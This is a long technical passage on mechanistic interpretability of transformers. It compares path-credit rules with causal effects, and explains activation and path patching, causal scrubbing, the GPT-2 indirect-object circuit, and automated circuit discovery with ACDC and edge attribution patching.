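Chen and colleagues first measured the strength of connections between components in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For a connection into an MLP block, they measured the size of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. For a connection into a head, they measured how much the earlier component's contribution to the attention score varies across positions, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

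They then subtracted a component's output from the input of every later attention block, or every later MLP block, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and the drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks, depending on the model.

These high correlations support only part of the method. The test covered only about five components per layer, which the researchers chose to span the range of scores. It also added up each component's connections to all later blocks, so it did not check individual connections. The connection strengths come from a calculation that precedes steps 1 to 5, so the correlations do not test how UNPACK divides credit along paths.

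The test on GPT-2 small bears more directly on paths. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Alice", and patching had already established three connections between kinds of heads that help produce it. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving heads and ranked the heads that fed them, leaving out layer 0. The expected kind of head appeared in at least 95% of runs, with a median rank of third or better. Heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among inputs to the query branch of the heads that copy the answer, but only tenth among inputs to the key branch, which agrees with the patching results.

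UNPACK can also add up the credit that reaches each input token. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared how much the correct token's probability fell when they erased the most-credited tokens first with how much it fell when they erased the least-credited first. UNPACK scored 0.085 on this measure and information flow routes scored 0.084, so UNPACK's more elaborate rule was hardly better on this task.

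#### Why layer 0 gets credit on every prompt

When Chen and colleagues included layer-0 heads in the rankings, those heads took many of the top places, even in control sentences with three different names, where there is no repeated name to suppress. For example, when they traced the heads that copy the answer, one layer-0 head received 13.1% of the credit on the original sentences and 16.7% on the controls. The credit given to a head that suppresses the repeated name fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

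Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prompt whether or not it involves the task. Their early position also gives them more chances to receive credit. Their output stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, so they can receive credit each time UNPACK passes it back from a later layer.

Part of the credit may also come from the rule itself. A component that writes nearly the same vector at every position adds nearly the same amount to all of a head's scores, which has almost no effect on attention. But Step 4 divides up the raw score, so the component can still receive credit. Unlike the path credits, the connection strengths avoid this problem by measuring variation across positions.

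### Contribution and causal effect

A contribution is the share of an output that a rule assigns to a component or path in the computation as it ran. A causal effect is the change in the output when someone alters that component or path. The two differ in the neuron example. Each path contributes 0.6 when the gate is frozen, but removing either path lowers the output by 0.2.

A causal effect also depends on what replaces the original value. Suppose a component adds 2 to the correct token's logit on every prompt and affects nothing else. Replacing its output with zero lowers the logit by 2, which matches its contribution, but replacing it with its output from another prompt changes nothing. A bias-like component can therefore make a large contribution and still be irrelevant to what distinguishes one prompt from another.

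Attention can produce the opposite mismatch, where a component has a large effect but gets almost no credit. Suppose a head's attention scores for two positions are 10 and 0, and one earlier component supplies the whole 10. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention. Removing the component would cut that to 50%, but the component gets no credit for the attention pattern if the decomposition treats that pattern as fixed.

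A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so it doesn't help estimate the effect here. The softmax is almost flat at this point, and the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a cause of missed components. It corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights after a key or query changes and using the gradient only for the computation after that.

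Sometimes the true effect of a single removal is also small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output drops only when both are suppressed.

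#### When later components erase earlier output

Contributions can also cancel because a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads and neurons do this, which would free space in the stream for other information. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023). Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to head L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output.

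The six heads were responding to L0H2's output when they removed most of it. When the researchers kept that output out of the values the heads read, 91% of it remained in the residual stream after the layer-2 attention block, compared with 12% normally.

Direct logit attribution counts L0H2's original output under L0H2 and the removal of that output under the layer-2 heads, so both can look important to a prediction even when they largely cancel. To demonstrate this, Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose logits L0H2's output tends to raise, and wrote prompts that those tokens would naturally complete. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution showed L0H2's output raising the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But the attribution stayed the same when they fed L0H2 unrelated text, so the head wasn't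 using the sentence to reach the answer.

Path expansion handles this case better because it separates the path through L0H2 alone from the paths through L0H2 and each layer-2 head. Adding all the terms through L0H2 shows how little remains. But Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model, so their result doesn't show how common erasure is.

Cancellation between contributions seems to be very common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split predictions into contributions from individual neurons and individual dimensions of each head's output. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

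This makes it hard to say how many parts a prediction depends on. In one model the size of GPT-2 small, the 53 largest contributions add up to 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values takes 23,971. Oskin prefers the smaller number, arguing that most of the opposing contributions come from housekeeping in the residual stream. But the smaller number doesn't show that the other parts are unnecessary. If positive contributions total 8 and negative ones total −7, the net is 1, and a few positive contributions can reach 0.9 while large amounts on both sides remain uncounted.

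#### Why removing a component costs less than its contribution

Oskin also removed the largest contributors and found that the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their combined contributions. The remaining components had changed their outputs, offsetting part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this response, called self-repair, for individual heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair accounts for 0.3.

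By one estimate, layer normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3, which offsets most of a lost contribution of 0.5.

Erasure explains some of the remaining self-repair, because neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output have less to cancel once that output is gone. Self-repair varies so much from token to token that no fixed correction would turn contributions into causal effects. On some tokens, the model's prediction even improves when a helpful head's output is replaced.

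### The choices in a credit rule

Any rule for crediting paths through a nonlinear model must specify which quantities stay fixed, what counts as the absence of an input, how to divide a product between its factors, and how to treat contributions that cancel. Requiring the credits to add up to the output does not determine these choices.

When a model multiplies two values, dividing the credit between them requires a convention. In Llama 3's MLP blocks, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, both computed from the residual stream. Golden holds one fixed and gives all the credit to the inputs of the other. Swapping their roles would reproduce the output equally well but could credit different components. Giving full credit to both factors counts the product twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is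 180, but the usual gradient calculation credits the input with 360. They halve the credit to correct this, and UNPACK's split into equal thirds is another such convention.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide credit less arbitrarily. They give each participant its average marginal effect over every order in which the participants could join. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, used them to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value. They computed the head's output for all eight combinations of these inputs, each taken from either an original prompt or an altered one. The query received most of the credit in heads that copy the answer, and the key received most of it in heads that suppress the repeated name.

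But the answer depends on the altered prompt, which defines what it means for a query, key or value to be absent. It also depends on what counts as a participant. In the neuron example, if the bias is always present, a path adds 0 when it joins first and 0.2 when it joins second, so each path gets the average, 0.1. If the bias is a third participant, each path gets about 0.37 and the bias about −0.53. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of participants. Three participants require eight combinations, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require 2¹⁴⁴.

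Another approach, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a line from a baseline input to the actual one. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied it within the layers of BERT, an older language model, to compare credits composed from separate blocks with credits for a whole layer. How well the two agreed depended mainly on the choice of baseline for attention.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues approximate each nonlinear block with polynomials, called jets, instead of using frozen values. The polynomials match the block around chosen points, such as the output of each earlier path. Expanding the blocks this way gives a sum of path terms plus a remainder, and the calculation needs no sample text. But the user chooses the points, the order of the polynomials and their weights, and the remainder may not shrink as the order rises. Some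 expansions came close to the model's logits in their experiments, though they describe the method as a way of rewriting a model, not approximating it.

A jet expansion can fail on this neuron. With only one path's 0.6 as input, the neuron is inactive and stays inactive under small changes to the input, so its Taylor polynomial there is zero at every order. The expansion around the two separate paths therefore assigns nothing to either path and leaves the whole output of 0.2 in the remainder.

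| Rule applied to the neuron | Credit to each path | Credit to the bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate | 0.6 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Effect of adding one path alone | 0 | none | 0 |
| Effect of removing one path | 0.2 | none | 0.4 |
| UNPACK | 0.1 | none | 0.2 |
| Shapley, bias always present | 0.1 | none | 0.2 |
| Shapley, bias as a participant | about 0.37 | about −0.53 | 0.2 |
| Jets around each separate path | 0 | none | 0 (remainder 0.2) |

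Four of these rules assign credits that add up to the neuron's output, but the credit they assign to a single path ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. None of the four predicts the drop of 0.2 from removing one path.

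## Testing paths by intervention

Researchers measure causal effects by changing something inside the model and running the rest of it again, usually with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find which MLP blocks process the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves each block's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one block's output with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block's output carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and are completed by a location, so the patch doesn't change information about the language or the type of answer.

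### Nodes, edges and paths

A model can be drawn as a graph in which each component is a node, and an edge joins two components when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Take three components in successive layers, each of which writes a single number:

a = x, b = 2a, c = a + b, output = a + b + c

On an input of 1 the components write 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 6. On an input of 0 everything is 0. An analyst can run the model on 1 and patch in the value of a from the run on 0 in three ways:

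| What the analyst patches | What changes | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node a | Everything that reads a gets 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Edge a → b | Only b gets 0, and b's new output goes everywhere | 2 | 4 |
| Path a → b → output | Only b gets 0, and c still reads the old b | 4 | 2 |

Four routes lead from a to the output. The direct route carries 1, the route through b carries 2, the route through c carries 1, and the route through b and then c carries 2. Patching the node changes all four, patching the edge changes the two that start with a → b, and patching the path changes one. Because the example is linear, each drop equals the sum of the values carried by the changed routes.

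Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that patching edges can distinguish but patching nodes can't. In the first, component A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching A or B changes C in both arrangements, but patching the edge from A to C changes C only in the second.

Hanna and colleagues used this precision in their study of how GPT-2 small completes a range of years. To test whether attention in layer 10 feeds the MLP block in the same layer, they patched two paths at once. Both ran from the attention layer into that MLP block. From there, one went straight to the logits, and the other passed through the MLP block in layer 11 before reaching the logits.

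This precision takes a lot of compute because testing each edge exactly requires a separate run. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which become 28,512 edges if the analyst treats the later head's query, key and value separately.

Researchers also use the term "path patching" for different procedures. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it by listing the senders (whose values change), the receivers (which get the changed values), and the frozen components (which keep their original values). The choice of frozen components can greatly affect the result. In the example above, changing a lowers c by 1 if b is frozen and by 3 if it isn't. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing, so its score for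 a pair of heads includes routes through components in between and, as the paper notes, doesn't establish direct communication.

### Giving each path its own input

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test explanations. A researcher first sorts all the model's paths into important and unimportant ones. The important paths then receive the text under study (the reference input x_r), while the unimportant paths receive some other text (the counterfactual input x_c). If the sorting is right, the output should hardly change. In the Colosseum experiment, by contrast, the researcher patches a part that might matter and looks for an effect.

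Different paths often share components, which makes it hard to give them different inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a network with two layers, f0 and f1:

A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

The value A has two uses. The layer f1 reads it, and it also passes straight to the output, so changing it would affect both. The researchers therefore apply an operation they call Treeify. Wherever several later parts use the same value, Treeify makes a separate copy for each of them, along with everything that feeds into it. The graph becomes a tree with one copy of the input for each path:

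G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Here x0 bypasses both layers, x1 goes through f0 only, x2 goes through f1 only, and x3 goes through both. If all four equal x, the result is the original G(x). To test the claim that f1 does not use f0's output, the researcher sets x3 to the counterfactual input and leaves the others unchanged. Patching f1's whole output would also have changed x2.

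If f0 multiplies its input by 0.5 and f1 by 0.2, this is the scalar network from the discussion of path expansion. With an input of 1, setting x3 to 0 lowers the output by 0.1, from 1.8 to 1.7, which matches the contribution that path expansion assigned to the path through both layers. But path patching also works when f1 is nonlinear, and it doesn't freeze attention patterns or gates. The layer f1 processes x2 and x3 together as usual.

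The drawback is that the effects of removing paths separately no longer sum to the effect of removing them together. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with two paths, removing either path lowers the output by 0.2, and removing both also lowers it by 0.2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input on all the unimportant paths. This saves computation, because many branches of the tree are then identical. If only x2 is important, the network computes

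f1(f0(x_c) + x_r) + f0(x_c) + x_c,

and the software can calculate f0(x_c) once and use it twice. Using one counterfactual also deals sensibly with erasure. Suppose f0 writes roughly −x, so that it removes x from the stream, much as six heads in GELU-4L removed most of L0H2's output. Patching just one of the two paths spoils the cancellation and changes the output. Patching both with the same text preserves it, so the pair correctly counts as unimportant. Two different texts would not cancel.

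### Average unexplained effect

Few explanations of a real network pass such a test perfectly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how badly an explanation fails. Let G_H be the model with the counterfactual input on its unimportant paths, and let δ be some measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the absolute difference in loss. The average unexplained effect is

AUE = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))],

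where E is the average over pairs of inputs. For comparison they compute the average total effect (ATE), which is the same quantity when every path gets the counterfactual. The two give a score:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

An explanation that counts every path as important scores 100%, and one that counts none scores 0%. A bad explanation can score below 0%, because patching some of the paths may disturb the model more than patching all of them.

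A large denominator can make a score look better than it is. If a model is usually right and very confident, feeding it an unrelated text raises its loss enormously. If that increase, the denominator, is 10, an explanation that shifts the loss by 0.5 scores 95%, even though 0.5 could be most of what the researcher wanted to explain. The number of paths also matters, because including every path always gives a score of 100%.

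### The induction experiment

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check how much of real induction heads' behaviour the minimal two-head mechanism explains. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. They trained it on OpenWebText and tested it on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 other passages from the same dataset. From the attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

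They patched only paths through the two induction heads and left all others intact. A score of 0% therefore means that an explanation does no better than feeding both heads an unrelated text, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. They then tested four explanations, each allowing more paths to carry the real text:

| Explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal mechanism | 28.2% |
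| Adds other routes from the same tokens, through all the layer-0 heads | 48.6% |
| Adds other recent tokens to the query and key | 55.2% |
| Adds the attended token itself to the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The researchers also tested the minimal mechanism's three claims one at a time, leaving the head's other two inputs intact. The claim that the value comes directly from the attended token explained 64.1%, the claim that the query comes directly from the current token explained 48.7%, and the claim that the key comes only through the previous-token head explained 53.3%. Tested together, the three claims explained only 28.2%.

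The first addition came from the attention patterns. Several layer-0 heads often attend to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the token there. An induction head can learn to read this copy along with the original embedding. Allowing for this raised the score to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query. The key barely improved, reaching 55.8%, even though the researchers had also let it receive the previous token through every layer-0 head. They suspected that the key needed tokens further back, which they had cut off in the same step.

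So they next allowed matches on several tokens. After "Dr Vera Lund", for example, a later "Dr Vera" is better evidence that "Lund" comes next than "Vera" alone is. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens and could supply this information. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens, and it raised the score for the query and key together from 52.5% to 59.5%.

To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were words that had appeared before, which suggested that head 1.5 also repeats earlier words when there is no induction pattern. This requires information about the token being attended to, so the researchers let that information into the head's key.

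The minimal mechanism therefore accounts for less than a third of what these two heads do on ordinary web text. Elhage and colleagues had warned that trained heads could be more complicated, so this doesn't refute the original account. But a head's matching and copying tables can look right in the weights and still leave out most of its effect. Even the fullest explanation shifts the loss by about 0.19 per token.

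### The choice of counterfactual

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number from 0 to 100, to show how much the replacement value matters. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. To find which of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small use N, the researchers gave each head the same prompt with a different number, gave it a prompt with random noise added to the number's embedding, or set its output to zero.

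Giving a head a different number identified fewer heads than adding noise did. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input lowered this to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1, while a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves.

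Patching noise into all the heads at once cut the chance of a numerical continuation to 26.9%. Patching in a different number left it at 88.1% but changed which numbers the model favoured. Patching in another number can therefore show how the model uses the size of N, but not how it recognises numbers at all.

Small changes in a prompt also affect which heads a test reveals. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the answer is "Alice", the first name. If Alice gives the drink in the counterfactual, the answer becomes "Bob", the second name. If the counterfactual also opens with "Bob and Alice", the answer is still "Bob", but it is now the first name, as in the original prompt. A head that tracks only the answer's position would show an effect with the first counterfactual but not the second. Neither would reveal a head that only detects a repeated name, because all three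 prompts repeat a name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploring a model and more varied ones for confirming an explanation.

Setting a component to zero, or to its average, requires no second prompt, but *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that it tests the wrong claim. Calling a component unimportant, it argues, usually means that the component's output carries no relevant information about the particular input. The model may still need the output to be of a normal size, or to contain some constant. Swapping in the component's output on another text removes the information but preserves these other properties. The combination of old and new values can still be abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching,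 often produce internal states outside the model's natural range.

#### Noising and denoising

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts a value from the counterfactual run, to test whether the model needs the original value to keep its behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and restores a value from the normal run, to test whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back.

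The ReLU neuron responds differently to noising and restoring. If the counterfactual sends 0 along both paths, noising either path sets the neuron's output to 0, but restoring just one has no effect. The neuron works like an AND gate, so only noising finds its inputs. The result is reversed for an OR gate, such as two heads that can each supply the answer. Removing one head has no effect while the other remains, but restoring one is enough to recover the answer.

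*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the noising and denoising effects the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. For each path into the neuron, the interaction is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. The paper proves that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves.

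Noising and denoising should therefore give similar results when the prompts are nearly alike, and this is what they found. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by their effects on sentences about who gave what to whom. When the counterfactual only swapped the names, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When it used three different names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. A ranking of heads by importance can thus depend heavily on the direction of patching.

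### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which paths matter, but not what information they carry. A researcher could correctly identify a head as important and still be wrong about what it computes. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests both which paths matter and what they carry.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. A researcher believes that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part C doesn't matter, and part D checks whether either condition holds. If this is right, swapping A's activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should not hurt the network's performance, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input.

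Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, all at once:

1. Choose a reference input at random and start at the model's output.
2. For each important part that feeds the current one, choose a random input on which that part's supposed value is the same as on the reference input.
3. For all the unimportant parts that feed the current one, use activations from a single random input.
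4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important part, with its newly chosen input as the reference, until reaching the model's inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture and compare the model's average loss with the original.

Path patching is the special case in which a researcher makes no claim about what the important parts represent. It needs two inputs at a time, whereas one of Redwood Research's explanations combined up to 51 inputs.

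That explanation concerned a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. According to the researchers, two heads checked that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and began with an opening one. A third head checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. The explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance when the researchers added details of how the first two heads got their information, 84% when they added details for the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood Research concluded that its explanation was reasonably accurate but wrong in several subtle ways.

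In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team also tested induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. They made no claims about what the important parts represented, so the test was close to path patching. The minimal mechanism recovered 35% of the reduction in loss that the induction heads provided. One refined explanation reached 91% by letting several layer-0 heads pass on whatever they computed. A more specific one, which treated three of those heads as always attending to the current token, reached 86%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because the team measured only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help, and they compared average losses instead of averaging the absolute change on each token.

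It is also unclear how high a score should be. A researcher who helped create causal scrubbing later said of such results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for instance to construct inputs that make the model fail. The low scores were one reason the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

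### What a passed test leaves open

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Suppose five identical parts of a model vote on its answer, and a researcher lists only three as important. Those three always agree, so they decide the vote whatever the other two do, and the average unexplained effect is zero. Patching the three would reverse the vote, so they would also look necessary. But any other three would pass both tests too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about OR gates, where an explanation that includes only one of the two inputs reproduces the gate's full effect.

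This can happen in real models even without identical voters. A model may use several rules of thumb that usually agree, and their combined output may pass through a function that flattens out once the evidence is strong. An explanation that includes most of the rules will then score almost as well as one that includes all of them. The missing rules would matter on inputs where they disagree with the rest.

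Errors can also cancel across examples. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number with the last number from another list. Half the time the two numbers are the same and the error remains 2. Otherwise, the error is equally likely to fall to 0 or rise to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

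The average unexplained effect reveals this mistake because it takes the absolute change on each example before averaging. The error changes by 2 on half the lists, so the average unexplained effect is 1. But any average can hide a large failure on rare inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead when rare failures matter, though a researcher who samples a limited number of texts may miss the worst ones.

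Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every text that mentions a country contains a capital letter, and no other text does, a researcher could mistake a detector of capital letters for a detector of countries. The test would not reveal the mistake, because every permitted swap would preserve both properties.

For the same reason, a score applies only to the texts that produced it. On the number prompts, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough to recover 98.0% of the loss. Those prompts differed only in the number, so the test provides little evidence of what the other 136 heads do, and the eight could do quite different things in other sentences.

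## Circuits as selected sets of edges

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could sort paths into important and unimportant ones because their model had only two layers and they started with a hypothesis. A twelve-layer model has far too many paths to sort, so researchers usually select edges instead. They represent the model as a graph, keep a small set of edges, and replace the values on the rest with values from a different prompt or with averages. If the model still performs some task, they call the kept edges a circuit for that task.

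### From paths to edges

The size of the graph depends on what counts as a separate connection. A head's query, key and value can depend on different earlier components, so researchers often give every head three inputs. In GPT-2 small, each input of a head in layer l can read from the embedding and from 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) in every earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13l sources. An MLP block can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer. Adding up layers 0 to 11 gives

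- edges into heads: 12 × 3 × Σ(1 + 13l) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
- edges into MLP blocks: Σ(13 + 13l) = 1,014
- edges into the output: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

for a total of 32,491.

A computer can test that many edges one by one, but it cannot test every path through the twelve layers this way. Under the same conventions, each attention layer multiplies the number of paths by 37, because a path can skip the layer or enter any of 12 heads through any of three inputs. Each MLP block doubles the number, so twelve layers give 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths. The earlier figure of 13¹² was smaller because it left out MLP blocks and routes through queries and keys.

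The graph is so much smaller because each edge stands for every path that runs through it. An edge from a head in layer 5 to the query of a head in layer 6 lies on about 3 × 10¹⁹ paths, and removing it cuts them all. Grouping paths this way loses information about which ones matter. Suppose head B reads from A1 and A2, heads C1 and C2 both read from B, and only the routes A1 → B → C1 and A2 → B → C2 matter. A circuit must include all four edges, so it also contains A1 → B → C2 and A2 → B → C1, and it would look the same if those were the two routes that mattered.

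### The indirect-object circuit

Many of the experiments so far have used sentences about who gave what to whom, which come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is called indirect object identification. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Alice", because only that name has not been repeated. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences.

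Wang and colleagues selected heads at particular token positions. They worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that fed the ones they had already identified. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. The average preserves the grammar and the presence of a name, but not the fact that a name repeats.

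Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Five of the groups form the main route:

1. At the second "Bob", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Bob" and write down its position.
2. Induction heads reach the same result another way. Through K-composition with previous-token heads, they attend from the second "Bob" to "went", the word that followed the first "Bob".
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Bob" and carry forward what the earlier heads wrote there. This is V-composition. (S stands for the subject, here Bob.)
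4. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which is Q-composition. The name movers attend less to "Bob", so they attend mostly to "Alice" and copy it to the output.

The other two groups are the negative name movers, which include L10H7, and the backup name movers, which take over when researchers knock out the regular ones.

This route mostly carries the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that altered the position signal, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads therefore do something other than their usual job of predicting the next token in a repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues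 did not work out how these heads produce the position signal.

#### Three tests of the circuit

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit with every other head knocked out, and F the average logit difference between the two names. Wang and colleagues tested three properties of the circuit.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

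Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. This test would expose a circuit that left out a redundant mechanism, because the model could still use that mechanism after other heads were removed. Checking all 2²⁶ sets is infeasible, so the researchers tested only some of them. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets that revealed this combined heads from several groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

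Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in some setting. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made it important. With that set removed, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have looked better than the more complete circuit, but it failed the completeness test more easily because knocking out whole groups of heads was enough to make it behave differently from the model.

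Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" to a story about John and Mary raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

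All these tests left the MLP blocks in place. Removing every MLP block after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on a large amount of computation that the account doesn't explain.

### Removing edges one at a time

Finding that circuit took a long series of experiments by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It measures damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The user supplies normal prompts, altered prompts and a threshold τ:

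1. Start with the full graph and go through the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, run the model with that edge carrying its value from the altered prompt. Edges already removed carry altered values too.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until no edges remain to test.

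ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on the task of completing a range of years. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 raise the divergence by 0.9. The order of testing can also affect which edges remain. If two heads form an OR gate, ACDC removes the edge from the head it tests first and keeps the edge from the other, so the circuit includes only half the mechanism.

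Conmy and colleagues reported that the order changed their results in one case. ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. It did not recover the negative name movers when the researchers measured damage by the logit difference between the names, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when the replacement values came from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

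### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching an edge from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(u_altered − u_normal) · ∂L/∂(input to v),

where L is a measure of performance, such as a logit difference. The first factor is how much the edge's value would change, and the second is how sensitive L is to such a change.

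This is fast because the inputs to a component are summed. All the edges into v share one gradient, and all the edges out of u share one change in value. In GPT-2 small, 157 changes and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Computing them takes two forward passes for the changes and one backward pass for the gradients. The user then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

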